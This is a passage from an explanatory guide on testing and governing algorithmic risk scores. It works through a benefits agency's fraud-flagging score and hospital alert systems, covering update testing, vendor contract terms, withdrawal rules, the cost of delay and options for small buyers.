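The agency can test an update with little extra work because it has kept the 2,000 applications from the silent run. Suppose the new version also flags 200 of them, including 160 that the original version flagged. Reviewers have already investigated those 160, the 40 that only the original flagged, and probably six or seven of the 40 that only the new version flags. They can complete the comparison with about 33 more investigations, or 100 hours of work. The agency then runs the update silently for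 a week to check the live feed. It should compare every update with the original version in this way, and add recent cases as the old ones become less typical.

The vendor must not see which of these applications proved wrong, or it could tune the next version to them. Lonkar goes further and calls for fresh test cases for every update, which is sounder but would cost this agency another 500 investigations each time. (Lonkar has tested the method only in a simulation.)

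All of this depends on terms that the agency must obtain before it signs:

- The agency can export every score, input and version number, including after the contract ends.
- The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any update and keeps the old version running until the agency has finished its test.
- The vendor reports faults that other customers find.
- The agency may share its results with auditors and other customers.
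- The fee doesn't rise with the number of flags or the money recovered.
- The agency can leave without penalty if a stopping rule leads to withdrawal.

The contract should also specify who monitors what, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends. The vendor is better placed to notice software faults, and the agency to notice complaints from honest people.

### When to withdraw

A pause ends when someone has found and fixed the cause, while withdrawal is for problems that more fixing is unlikely to solve. The agency could commit to withdrawing the score if, after a year, the offices using it find no more errors per reviewer hour than the old process did. It could also commit to withdrawal if two pauses have the same unexplained cause, or if the vendor refuses access to data or updates the score without notice.

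The agency should also stop using the score if it stops paying for the audits of unflagged applications. Those audits were part of the reason for allowing a launch on limited evidence, and they could easily be cut when budgets shrink. After withdrawing the score, the agency keeps the records, reopens the decisions that relied on faulty flags and tells the people affected.

### The cost of delay

Delaying a score's release to test it can lead to avoidable deaths if the score works. Kaiser Permanente's programme for patients who deteriorate in hospital avoided roughly one death for every 26 patients who reached its alert threshold. If another hospital had 100 such patients a month and could achieve the same result, an eight-week delay would lead to about seven more deaths.

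This objection is strong, but it applies mainly where good evidence already exists, and that evidence also shortens the delay. A hospital that copies Kaiser's whole programme can rely on the existing study and check only that its data feed works, that the threshold suits its patients and that someone answers the alerts. Those checks may take two or three weeks. A hospital with an unproven score can't assume that delay harms patients. In the trial of kidney injury alerts, more patients died with the alerts than without them at two of the six hospitals.

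In the benefits example, the agency can estimate how much money it would lose by being cautious. During step 1, the four offices without the score receive about 12 incorrect applications a week that the score would have flagged. If the old process catches a third of them, it misses eight a week, or 104 over 13 weeks. At an invented £400 each, the loss is £41,600, some of which the agency can recover later. Stopping payment on every flagged application in all five offices would have held up about 455 honest applicants over the same period. People will disagree about whether avoiding those delays justifies the loss, but the agency should have both figures when it decides.

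An organisation that runs trials can shorten the next one by reusing earlier results. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes carrying over patients from a previous trial if their decisions and outcomes would have been comparable under the new model. The clearest example is a patient whom both versions would have flagged. The method includes a checklist for deciding when reuse is valid, but it requires data from an earlier trial.

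### Organisations too small to test

*Place-based evidence for clinical artificial intelligence implementation* (Hogg, Gunatilleke and Maniatopoulos, 2025) notes that local organisations have limited skills and guidance for judging clinical AI. Small caseloads also limit what a short test can show. After four weeks, an agency with 50 applications a week would have 200 scored cases, with about 20 flagged and six of those flagged correctly. If it audited 30 of the 180 unflagged cases, it would have an even chance of finding no missed cases. Finding none would be compatible with any sensitivity from about 25% to 100%.

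Ten such agencies using the same score could learn as much as the large one by pooling their cases. Each would still have to check its own data feed, and the score could fail at one agency without this being visible in the pooled figure. Anbil and Khot expect most trials of AI to take place at large academic centres, and they urge those centres to share what they learn with smaller hospitals.

Small buyers can also ask the vendor for results from customers of similar size, broken down by site, and for someone independent to run the test, since the vendor has an interest in the result. A small agency has little bargaining power on its own but has more when it buys as part of a group.

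The remaining option is not to buy the score. In the earlier example, the large agency with the score in all five offices would spend £3,750 a week investigating 50 flags, at three hours each and £25 an hour. Reviewers would find 15 wrong applications, five of which the old process would have caught. At £400 each, the other ten are worth £4,000. That leaves £250 a week after investigation to cover the licence and £2,250 of audits, so the agency would lose money. If the average error were £2,000, the same ten would be worth £20,000, which would easily cover the audits. An agency can do this sum before it signs, using its own average overpayment and the accuracy that the vendor's existing customers report.
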